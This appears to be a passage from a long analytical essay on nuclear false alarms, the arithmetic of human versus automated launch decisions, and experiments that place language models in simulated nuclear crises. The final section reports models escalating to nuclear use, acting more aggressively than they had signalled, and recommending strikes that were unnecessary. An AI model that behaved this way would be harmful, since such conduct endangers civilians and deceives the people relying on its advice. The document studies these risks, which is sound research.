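Forden, Podvig and Postol reconstruct the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). The satellite viewed the missile fields in Montana from a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. High clouds then reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which registered it as hot missile exhaust. The Soviet Union later added a satellite with a very different viewing angle, so that at least one satellite would always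 be free of reflections.

According to Physics Today, Petrov gave three main reasons for calling the alarm false. He expected the United States to attack with a barrage rather than five missiles, he doubted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. RFE/RL also quotes him describing "a funny feeling in my gut" to a reporter.

The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence that the alarm was false. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, so they would not have detected American missiles until roughly halfway through a 30-minute flight. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) reports that Petrov made his judgement in less than five minutes. At that point the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack.

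Many accounts also wrongly describe Petrov as keeping the warning to himself. The Conversation praises his decision not to inform his superiors, and Murray, in *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, writes that he did not pass the warning on. The computer had already alerted the General Staff automatically, and Podvig writes that Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. Petrov's role was to advise, and although his advice was good, his superiors still had to accept it.

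Kallenborn (2022), in *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, argues that if Petrov had been a machine programmed to respond to a high-confidence warning, the error would have started a nuclear war. That would be true only if the machine had the authority to launch, which Petrov did not have. By Podvig's account, even if Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, they would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, and none would have occurred. If Podvig is right, this rule, which officials had adopted years earlier, protected the world at least as well as Petrov's judgement did.

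The rule was only a practice, since the equipment would also have allowed a launch on warning alone. Russia's published doctrine has mentioned that option since 2020, although Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

### An exercise and a research rocket

In November 1983 NATO staff practised the steps towards nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. In its scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and NATO eventually used nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* gives the alarming version of what followed, in which NATO loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft, Soviet observers could not tell they were dummies, and Soviet forces readied real ones. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, then advised his superiors not to respond in kind.

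In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles disputes that there was a near miss. Drawing on archives across the former Warsaw Pact, he argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. RYaN, the intelligence project that supposedly raised the alarm, was still in early development. Other historians disagree, and Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrects even the dates in a leading account of the exercise. Miles has the advantage of evidence from the side that supposedly panicked. He accepts that Western documents contain ample support for the near miss, but thinks the people who wrote them were wrong. If he is right, Perroots had no error to correct, but his restraint was still sensible, and an automated system that matched every rise in the other side's alert level would not have shown it.

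In the last case, on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. They had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. The rocket flew like a missile launched from an American submarine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the radar operators' alert reached a duty general, who sent it to the highest level, perhaps because he feared that even one missile could explode high above Russia and disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Within minutes, officers tracking the rocket saw that it was heading away from Russia.

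Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) gives conflicting accounts of the danger. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Both the government and the military had motives to exaggerate. Russia was doing badly in Chechnya and had reason to remind the world of its arsenal, and the officers who ran the warning system opposed a plan to put it under another service. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out, so the disagreement may remain unresolved.

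### What a machine would have done

Suppose that in each case a preset system, step 4 on the scale of delegation, had held the authority to launch.

| Case | Source of the error | Source of the correction | What preset launch would probably have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, October 1962 | Human: the captain mistook harassment for war | Human: Arkhipov, helped by a blocked stairway | Held, unless its conditions included gunfire near the submarine |
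| NORAD test software, November 1979 | Both, or unknown | Both: officers compared the display with direct sensor data | Launched if it relied on NORAD's display, held if it read the sensors |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Machine, made worse by poor message design | Both: officers found no sensor data and no logical pattern | The same as in 1979, though a simple consistency check might have stopped it |
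| Petrov's alarm, September 1983 | Machine: satellites misread sunlight | Human: Petrov, with more checks above him | Launched if five missiles from one source were enough, otherwise held |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | Human, if there was an error | Human: Perroots, if anything needed correcting | Held, because nobody had launched a missile |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Both: a lost notice and a misclassified rocket | Both: officers followed the radar track | Held, unless one missile was enough |

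The entries in the last column depend almost entirely on the launch conditions. A system that trusted a single processed report of an attack would probably have started a war in 1979 and again in 1980, and perhaps in 1983. One that waited for several nuclear explosions would not have launched in any of the six cases. The record is therefore strong evidence against letting a machine launch on warning, and much weaker evidence against a dead hand that waits for explosions. PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* says that the world would barely have escaped nuclear war in 1995 if Russia had owned a machine that launched automatically on a warning of attack, but that there was little hard evidence such a machine existed.

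B-59 is the case where a machine looks better than a person, because software cannot be frightened by searchlights. But a lock on the torpedo that required a code from Moscow would have stopped Savitsky just as well, without giving a machine the power to launch.

It is harder to say what an AI free to decide for itself would have done in these crises. Brookings suggests that one trained on the doctrine of the day might have started a war in 1962 or in either of the 1983 cases. During the missile crisis, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba, and an AI trained on the same assumptions might well have agreed. Because those advisers were human, the example shows the danger of conventional wisdom more than that of machines. Brookings also concedes that a very good AI might have recognised that restraint was right, perhaps better than some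 people would.

Odom took a different lesson from the chip. In a memorandum to Brzezinski that June, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged the White House to move away from plans that depended on responding quickly to a warning. He wanted forces and communications that could survive a very large attack and answer it "at a time of our choosing".

### Whether anyone would have written Petrov's rule

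Defenders of automation can reasonably reply to the Petrov story that most of his reasoning was simple enough to program. A machine could have followed instructions to disregard any attack of fewer than, say, 50 missiles and any attack that radar had not confirmed. It would have reached his conclusion sooner, without the 15 seconds of shock that he described to the journalist David Hoffman. The Soviet software already did part of this. Podvig reports that it graded alarms by size, from a single target to a group of targets to a massive launch.

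But designers in 1983 had respectable reasons not to write either instruction. The Soviet Union built the satellites to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, and a rule to wait for the radars would have wasted the extra minutes. A rule to disregard small attacks would have left the leadership exposed to one. The commander of Soviet missile defences called the American missiles about to arrive in Europe a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple", and in Brookings's view a different officer could have taken five missiles for an attempt to kill the country's leaders. In 1995, fear of a high-altitude explosion may have been enough to send an alert about one rocket to Russia's leaders.

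Petrov's distrust of the satellites would have been the hardest part to program. A designer can give a new sensor less weight than an old one, but only by admitting that the new one might not work. Petrov believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the state had rushed a flawed system into service. An organisation like that is unlikely to have programmed its computer to give the satellites' warnings less weight.

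American engineers came close to testing the question in June 1980. After the alarm on 3 June they knew exactly what the error looked like, and they installed a program to recognise it if it recurred. It recurred three days later, but the program did not identify it immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again. A fix written in three days is weak evidence about what careful designers could do in years. Strategic Air Command's standing instructions are better evidence. The system had a built-in cross-check between sensors, but until that June the command instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards it told him to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

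Long before Petrov's alarm, Soviet planners chose to wait for explosions, a general rule that would have covered every false alarm in the table. Nobody foresaw the particular faults, such as sunlit clouds or twos in place of zeros, so there were no rules for them. A state willing to give up speed can write good rules in advance, but a state that wants its machine to launch within minutes has to rely on foreseeing the faults.

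A modern language model would probably flag five missiles as a strange first strike even without the rule, because its training data would include many retellings of Petrov's story. There is less reason to expect it to catch the next fault, which nobody has written about yet.

### Only the cases that ended well

In all six cases, somebody caught the error or there was no error to catch. This is weak evidence that people are reliable, because an incident that ended in nuclear war would not be listed as a near miss. Any list of near misses will show people succeeding every time, however unreliable they are.

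Six successes would be weak evidence even without that problem. If people failed to stop 3 in every 10 serious errors, they would still stop six in a row about 12 percent of the time (0.7^6). The absence of any accidental nuclear war since 1945 is better evidence, because it also covers incidents that nobody has heard of. How much better depends on how many serious errors there have been, which is unknown.

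The record has large gaps. All six cases involve the United States or its NATO allies facing the Soviet Union or Russia, and none comes from inside the command system of any other nuclear state. Podvig describes the Soviet record as "fragmentary and incomplete", with almost no documents on accidents, though he is fairly confident that the most serious ones are known. The submarine commanders suppressed the B-59 story for almost 40 years, and the Americans who were harassing the submarine did not know what had nearly happened. Miles observes that so few nuclear cases are available that revising one changes the whole picture, and that they are scarce partly because of secrecy and partly because of obliviousness.

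American secrecy is milder, but it has also delayed the release of records. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and Odom wondered how to spend the four or five minutes he thought he had left. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published the records of that night more than four decades later. The government did not declassify the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memorandum on the 1980 alarms, until January 2025. Some errors left no records to declassify, because before June 1980 NORAD did not record false data caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen thought such errors might occur two or three times a year.

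The record is also biased against machines. People were the last check in each of these systems, so a person was bound to get the credit for the final correction. When software filters out a false signal before any officer sees it, nobody writes a history of it. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held over eighteen months to assess detections that might have threatened North America, and only four at the next level up, but nobody has counted the signals that the computers discarded without a conference. No state is known to have let a machine launch by itself, so there is no list of a machine's successes and failures to compare with the human one.

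The record also makes people look more reliable than they are, because none of the four computer and radar alarms came during an acute crisis like that of 1962, although relations were very tense in the autumn of 1983. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks American officials might have been jumpier if the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation. An officer's judgement matters most when he expects war, and Savitsky is the only person in the six cases who clearly did.

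The comparison between human and machine error is incomplete because nobody knows whether the people who correctly dismissed false alarms would have believed a real one in time. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers who recognised the false data in 1980, but noticed confusion afterwards and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead somebody to ignore a real one.

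## The arithmetic of false alarms

An officer who dismissed every warning of nuclear attack as false would almost always be right, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. That rarity also makes it hard for even a very good machine to give a warning worth believing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the probability that a warning is real.

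### How likely a warning is to be real

Let a be the number of real attacks expected per year, d the chance that the warning system detects an attack, and f the number of serious false alarms per year. The system then gives ad true warnings a year and f false ones, and the chance that any one warning is real is the share of true warnings in the total:

P(real | warning) = ad / (ad + f)

Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes once in 10,000 years, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and produces two serious false alarms a year. Over 10,000 years it would give, on average, 0.99 true warnings and 20,000 false ones, so about one warning in 20,000 would be real.

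The figure for false alarms has some historical basis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses American data from 1977 to 1983, when either zero or two alarms a year led to a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle of the system's three levels of alert. NORAD has released no such figures since the mid-1980s. The figure for real attacks is a guess. If an attack came once in 1,000 years, about one warning in 2,000 would be real. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that probabilities of this kind may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them.

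Even if AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one every 50 years, and still detected 99 percent of attacks, only about one warning in 200 would be real. Raising detection to 100 percent would hardly help, since it would add one true warning every million years.

A machine's stated confidence can be very different from this figure. According to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty in October 1960, after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. A number like that may measure only how closely the signals resemble an attack, which is a poor guide to whether one is under way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes calibration, the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right, among its tests of reliability, but nobody can check a nuclear warning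 system's calibration against real attacks.

All this applies to an ordinary year. In a crisis, an attack is more likely, so a warning is more likely to be real. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of attack during a month-long crisis. With two false alarms a year, a warning that month would have about a 6 percent chance of being real. With the improved machine, the chance would be 86 percent, which is probably the best numerical argument for better warning software.

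But the 86 percent figure holds only if a crisis produces no extra false alarms. If a crisis made false alarms ten times as common, the figure would drop to 37 percent. There is reason to expect some increase. During the Cold War, NORAD worried that an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis might be sabotage, and was prepared to treat it as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues also quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. Political tension plus one faulty sensor could therefore have produced a high-confidence warning. Tension should affect the estimate under Bayes' rule too, but only by as much as it raises the chance of attack, and there is no reason to think that it is as strong evidence as a radar signal.

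### Human, machine or both

Suppose also that a person decides whether to launch, and wrongly approves one false alarm in 1,000. With two false alarms a year, that person would start a war by accident about once in 500 years. The improved machine acting alone would launch on every false alarm it raised, or once in 50 years. It would be ten times as dangerous as the person, even though it raises a hundred times fewer false alarms, because nobody would reject the ones that remained.

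A machine that replaces a person lowers the accident rate only if it removes a larger share of false alarms than the person did. If the person would believe one false alarm in 1,000, the machine must cut false alarms more than a thousandfold. If leaders would believe one in 50, a hundredfold reduction would be enough to make the machine safer. We can't tell from the near misses which figure is closer to the truth, so someone who thinks leaders would be fooled often enough could accept this arithmetic and still choose the machine.

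If a launch requires both the person and the machine to agree, the risk depends on how often the person approves the machine's false alarms. If the person still approves only one in 1,000, an accidental launch would happen once in 50,000 years (0.02 × 0.001 per year), much less often than with either alone. But people may come to trust a machine that is hardly ever wrong. If the person approved half of the machine's false alarms, an accidental launch would happen once every 100 years, five times as often as with the person and the old, noisy warning system. Adding the machine makes an accidental war more likely if the person approves more than 10 percent of its false alarms.

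These designs also differ in how many real attacks they miss. Suppose the person rejects one real warning in ten, or answers it too late, and a person who defers to the machine makes one of these errors with only one real warning in 100.

| Who must approve a launch | Accidental launch | Real attacks left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Person, with the old warning system | Once in 500 years | 10.9% |
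| Improved machine | Once in 50 years | 1% |
| Both, with independent errors | Once in 50,000 years | 10.9% |
| Both, with a person who defers to the machine | Once in 100 years | 2% |

Deference also has a benefit, since a person who believes the machine when it is wrong will also believe it when it is right. The calculation assumes that the improved machine detects as many attacks as the old system, which is the only reason joint approval misses no more of them than the person alone. Engineers would probably reduce false alarms partly by requiring stronger evidence before the machine reports an attack, and it would then miss more real ones.

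On these inputs, replacing the person with the machine would add 180 accidental launches over 10,000 years and increase the expected number of attacks answered by about 0.1. That is roughly 1,800 accidental launches for every extra attack answered. Counting the attacks that a machine might deter would change little, since only one attack is expected in that time. For deterrence to make up for 180 accidents, deliberate attacks would have to occur about every 56 years under human control.

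Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms at the risk of missing an attack, since a warning that comes too late to act on is not much better than a missed attack. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, proposed a method for calculating the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond under four launch policies, from launch on impact to launch on warning. Their model accounts for both malfunctions in the command system and the destruction of the forces meant to retaliate. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst's choice of when to raise an alarm, and adds that the right moment depends on how much time the response needs.

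### Why the checks fail together

The once-in-50,000-years figure is right only if the person and the machine make unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes would probably be related, partly because the false alarms that get past a good machine are the ones that look most like a real attack. The machine would throw out the easy cases, such as a rising moon, before the person saw them, so the person's good record on easy cases would be weak evidence of how well they would judge the rest.

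In the worst case, every alarm that would fool the person also fools the machine. The person is fooled by one in 1,000 of the original alarms and the machine by one in 100, so the person would approve one in ten of the alarms the machine lets through. That is the break-even point, where joint approval is only as safe as the person alone, provided the person judges each alarm in the same way as before.

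Shared sensors push the design towards that worst case. If a satellite fault or a simulated attack corrupts the data that both the machine and the person use, the person's judgement adds little to the machine's. A person who can telephone an individual radar station is a better check on the machine than one looking at the machine's summary.

Only deference can push the figure past 10 percent, because it changes the person's judgement. An officer who would have doubted the raw data accepts it because the machine has confirmed it. The false-alarm algorithm that Sankaran proposed in War on the Rocks should reduce this danger, since it would never report that an attack was real. But a leader who knew that the algorithm usually found a flaw in false alarms might still take its failure to find one as confirmation.

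The calculation also fails for deliberate deception, such as the forged warning that NTI fears hackers could insert, because the error rates in the table describe accidents. An intruder could test thousands of forged attacks on a copy of the machine, choose one that fooled it, add details likely to convince the officers, and wait for a crisis. The intruder could then make both the machine and the officers wrong at the same time. Barrett and colleagues treat the timing of false alarms as random, including any caused by nuclear terrorists, but acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for terrorists.

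Using several machines, as Lowther and McGiffin suggest, has the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, discusses the best-known experiment on the question, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, a hypothesis Knight and Leveson rejected with 99 percent confidence.

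Two algorithms that sometimes fail together can still be safer than one, but the experiment shows that multiplying their failure rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often both will fail. Borning is suspicious of such calculations for hardware too, and cites the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a fire in one cable tray in 1975 disabled a large number of supposedly redundant safety systems.

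### Error rates too small to test

No practical trial could show whether the joint design is as safe as the multiplication suggests. To be 95 percent confident that accidental launches happen less than once in 50,000 years, testers would need about 150,000 years of operation without one. A shorter trial could easily mislead them. Even if the true rate were once in 500 years, no better than the person alone, the system would have an 82 percent chance of running for a century without an accidental launch, and everyone involved might by then regard it as proven.

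Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Testing one copy long enough to expect a single failure would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system handles one input a month and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. A defender of automated retaliation could cite this exception, since serious alarms are rare and a computer could work through hundreds of thousands of simulated ones over a weekend. I think the defender would be right about the testing time.

 

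The harder problem is making the tests realistic. A statistical guarantee for a learned system applies to the mix of inputs that the system will meet in operation, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a procedure for calculating a range that provably contains a program's true failure rate with a chosen level of confidence. But somebody still has to decide which inputs to sample and how common each one would be in a nuclear crisis.

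Borning pointed out in 1987 that, as far as the public knew, neither superpower had ever tested its command system with both sides on high alert, and that doing so on purpose would be unacceptably dangerous. Simulations are a poor substitute because designers test only for circumstances they have thought of. Mathematical proof has the same limitation. Even if engineers had proved that the 1960 system met its specification, it would still have reported the moon as an attack, because the specification didn't account for the moon.

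Other industries set strict standards for accidents far smaller than a nuclear war. In Britain, the chance of a reactor failure that could kill more than 100 people should be below one in 10 million per year, according to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024). Even under the optimistic assumption of independence, the safest design in the table would exceed that limit 200 times over. A human president would exceed it by much more, and nobody can verify a president's error rate by testing either. The difficulty of testing is therefore more a reason to distrust precise claims about any of these designs than to assume that people are safe.

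### Published estimates of accidental war

Nobody can measure the rate of accidental nuclear war, so analysts have tried to estimate it from the events that would lead to one. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to such a war. In the main branch, a serious false alarm occurs, officers escalate it to the highest level of conference, and the leader decides to launch. They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges they considered credible.

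The estimated chance of inadvertent war averaged 2 percent per year, with a median of 0.9 percent. The middle 90 percent of estimates ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, a factor of 350. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times lowered the average to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. The estimates also depend on the assumptions that a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis most likely happens about once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days, that false alarms are as common as they were in 1977–83, and that the Russian warning system works much like the American one.

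The least certain input is the chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm, because no leader ever has. For events that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from zero to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjust for the occasions on which the event could have happened and didn't. After n such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They knew of only one false alarm that made a leader explicitly consider a launch, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an estimate of one in three. If Podvig is right to doubt that the alarm reached Yeltsin, there were no such occasions, and the estimate rises to one in two. Both estimates mostly reflect the lack of data. They say that their method probably overstates some of the probabilities, but that the model also omits many ways the system could fail, and they put more weight on the ranges and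 trends than on any single figure.

In the model, cutting the number of false alarms reduces the risk of war by less than one might expect, because each false alarm that officers dismiss is evidence that they will dismiss the next one. With fewer alarms there is less of this evidence, so the estimated chance of a mistake on each alarm goes up. This is partly a quirk of the statistics, but real warning crews could also make more mistakes if they had less practice. If an AI system let through one serious alarm every 50 years, most officers would never have handled one.

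This model's average result is a 2 percent chance of accidental war each year, or about one war every 50 years. That is the same rate as the improved machine acting alone, and about ten times the rate of the person in the worked example, who causes an accidental war every 500 years. The published estimates are therefore so uncertain that people could be much safer than the machine or no safer at all.

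Other estimates put a broader risk at around 1 percent a year. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who wants risk analysis applied to deterrence, estimated the chance of deterrence failing from all causes at about that level. He assumes a constant yearly rate, though he recognises that the real risk has varied a great deal. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered nuclear war starting from a crisis, an accident or misperception, or a conventional conflict, and put its expected probability over the previous 66 years at more than 50 percent. Spread evenly, that is also about 1 percent a year.

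The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from Hellman and their estimate covers only one of the causes that he and Lundgren include. The historical record doesn't narrow the range much either. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war, from 1975 to 2012, rule out only yearly risks above 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Adding the years to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6 percent.

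Later researchers have been more cautious about giving a number. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start and compiled 60 historical incidents. They believe the probability can be calculated, but they did not calculate it because that would take more analysis than one paper could hold. None of these models includes an AI that judges whether an attack is real.

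The 2013 model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting when a war will happen. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines so far from each other's coasts that the missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. This wouldn't prevent false alarms, but it would give officers more time to recognize them. If both countries instead took their forces off alert half of the time, without the other side being able to tell when, the median risk would fall to 0.5 percent.

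## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

No AI model is known to have advised a leader in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have tested language models in simulated ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an early wargame in which a single model played all eight countries. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones.

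In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues presented a simulated crisis between the United States and China to both models and national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. But Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), who ran one of the larger experiments that followed, write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the earlier game had no nuclear options.

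### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The experiment made headlines that year. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

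On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then publicly signaled an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the signal, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender, through protests, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes, to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

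Payne also built in accidents. The nuclear part of the ladder began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Whenever a model chose an action from that part, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told it was an accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several small nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned them into an all-out attack.

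In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side passed the threshold that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. The count may be slightly too high, because it includes every action from a limited strike upwards, and two of the more severe actions are threats to launch an all-out attack, which a model could make without having fired anything. An accident could also push a model past the threshold. There were only three all-out attacks, and only one was deliberate.

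| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it crossed the tactical line | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| All-out nuclear attacks | None | Two, both by accident | One, deliberate |
| Actions that matched its signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

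Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. Claude was especially hard to predict. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at the lower nuclear levels 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signaled.

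Payne found that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model used any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices. Many people would call that backing down, so the finding depends partly on what Payne counted as withdrawal. Still, a leader who can pull back forces but cannot offer concessions lacks most of what diplomats use to end a crisis.

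GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against another model, but with one it won 75 percent. This covers only twelve games, and shuffling their results at random would produce a split this lopsided about 6 percent of the time. Its behaviour changed more clearly than its results. It crossed the tactical line in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one.

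### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the rungs was bigger. A model that held back against an escalating opponent was therefore bound to lose territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Threats of all-out attack also counted for less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which made a small strike useful. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out attack on the same turn, so a model that chose it alone could win.

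The models did not receive the numerical values assigned to the rungs of the escalation ladder, but they received the results of every turn and could learn from them. GPT-5.2's losing streak is therefore weak evidence that restraint fails in a real crisis.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. Payne gave one of the two leaders a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures. When Gemini deliberately launched an all-out attack, it did roughly what the briefing for that scenario recommended. The briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike, that hesitation meant annihilation, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations."

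Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under identical briefings, so the briefings cannot have determined the outcomes. This is a good answer to the charge that the models were only acting out a Cold War script, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would have been with a neutral briefing.

The effect of deadlines is hard to interpret because they came with particular scenarios, several of which described a threat to national survival. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the scenario can't be fully separated. The game also ended at the deadline. A model that was behind on the last turn had nothing to lose by using nuclear weapons, because there was no later turn in which its cities could be destroyed. Real leaders also face deadlines, but they have to live with the consequences of what they do.

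### 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested models without an opponent or a score. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers then varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

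In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, although it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

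The models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; for DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent. Some disagreement is harmless, such as switching between a conventional threat and conventional force. But an adviser that recommends a nuclear threat one day and no threat the next, given the same facts, gives a president little basis for a decision. Staff who asked only once would not know that the advice was unstable.

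The country being advised affected the nuclear-option rate more than the added pressure did. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because countries have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and some of the models' explanations cited that promise.

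Adding two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was in danger and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly.

The fixed options may have made the models look more forceful than they would be in conversation. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and 39 percent of the others. The 40 alternatives they wrote were mostly combinations or conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included anything nuclear.

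### Why 2 percent and 95 percent can both be right

Nuclear use appears in under 2 percent of the benchmark's answers and 95 percent of Payne's games. Part of the gap comes from counting different things. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two choices in each, or roughly 31 choices per game. If a model picked nuclear use in 2 percent of choices, and each choice were independent of the others, then

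1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47 percent

of games would include it. A low rate per answer is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a real crisis also involves many decisions. Choices in a crisis are not independent, of course, and one nuclear strike makes another much more likely.

The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from the tests. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a strategy game. Alpha's leaders expected to win, only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt didn't mention civilians. In one version, Alpha was certain to win without launching, but GPT-5.2 still recommended launching in all 30 English runs.

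GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results can be compared directly.

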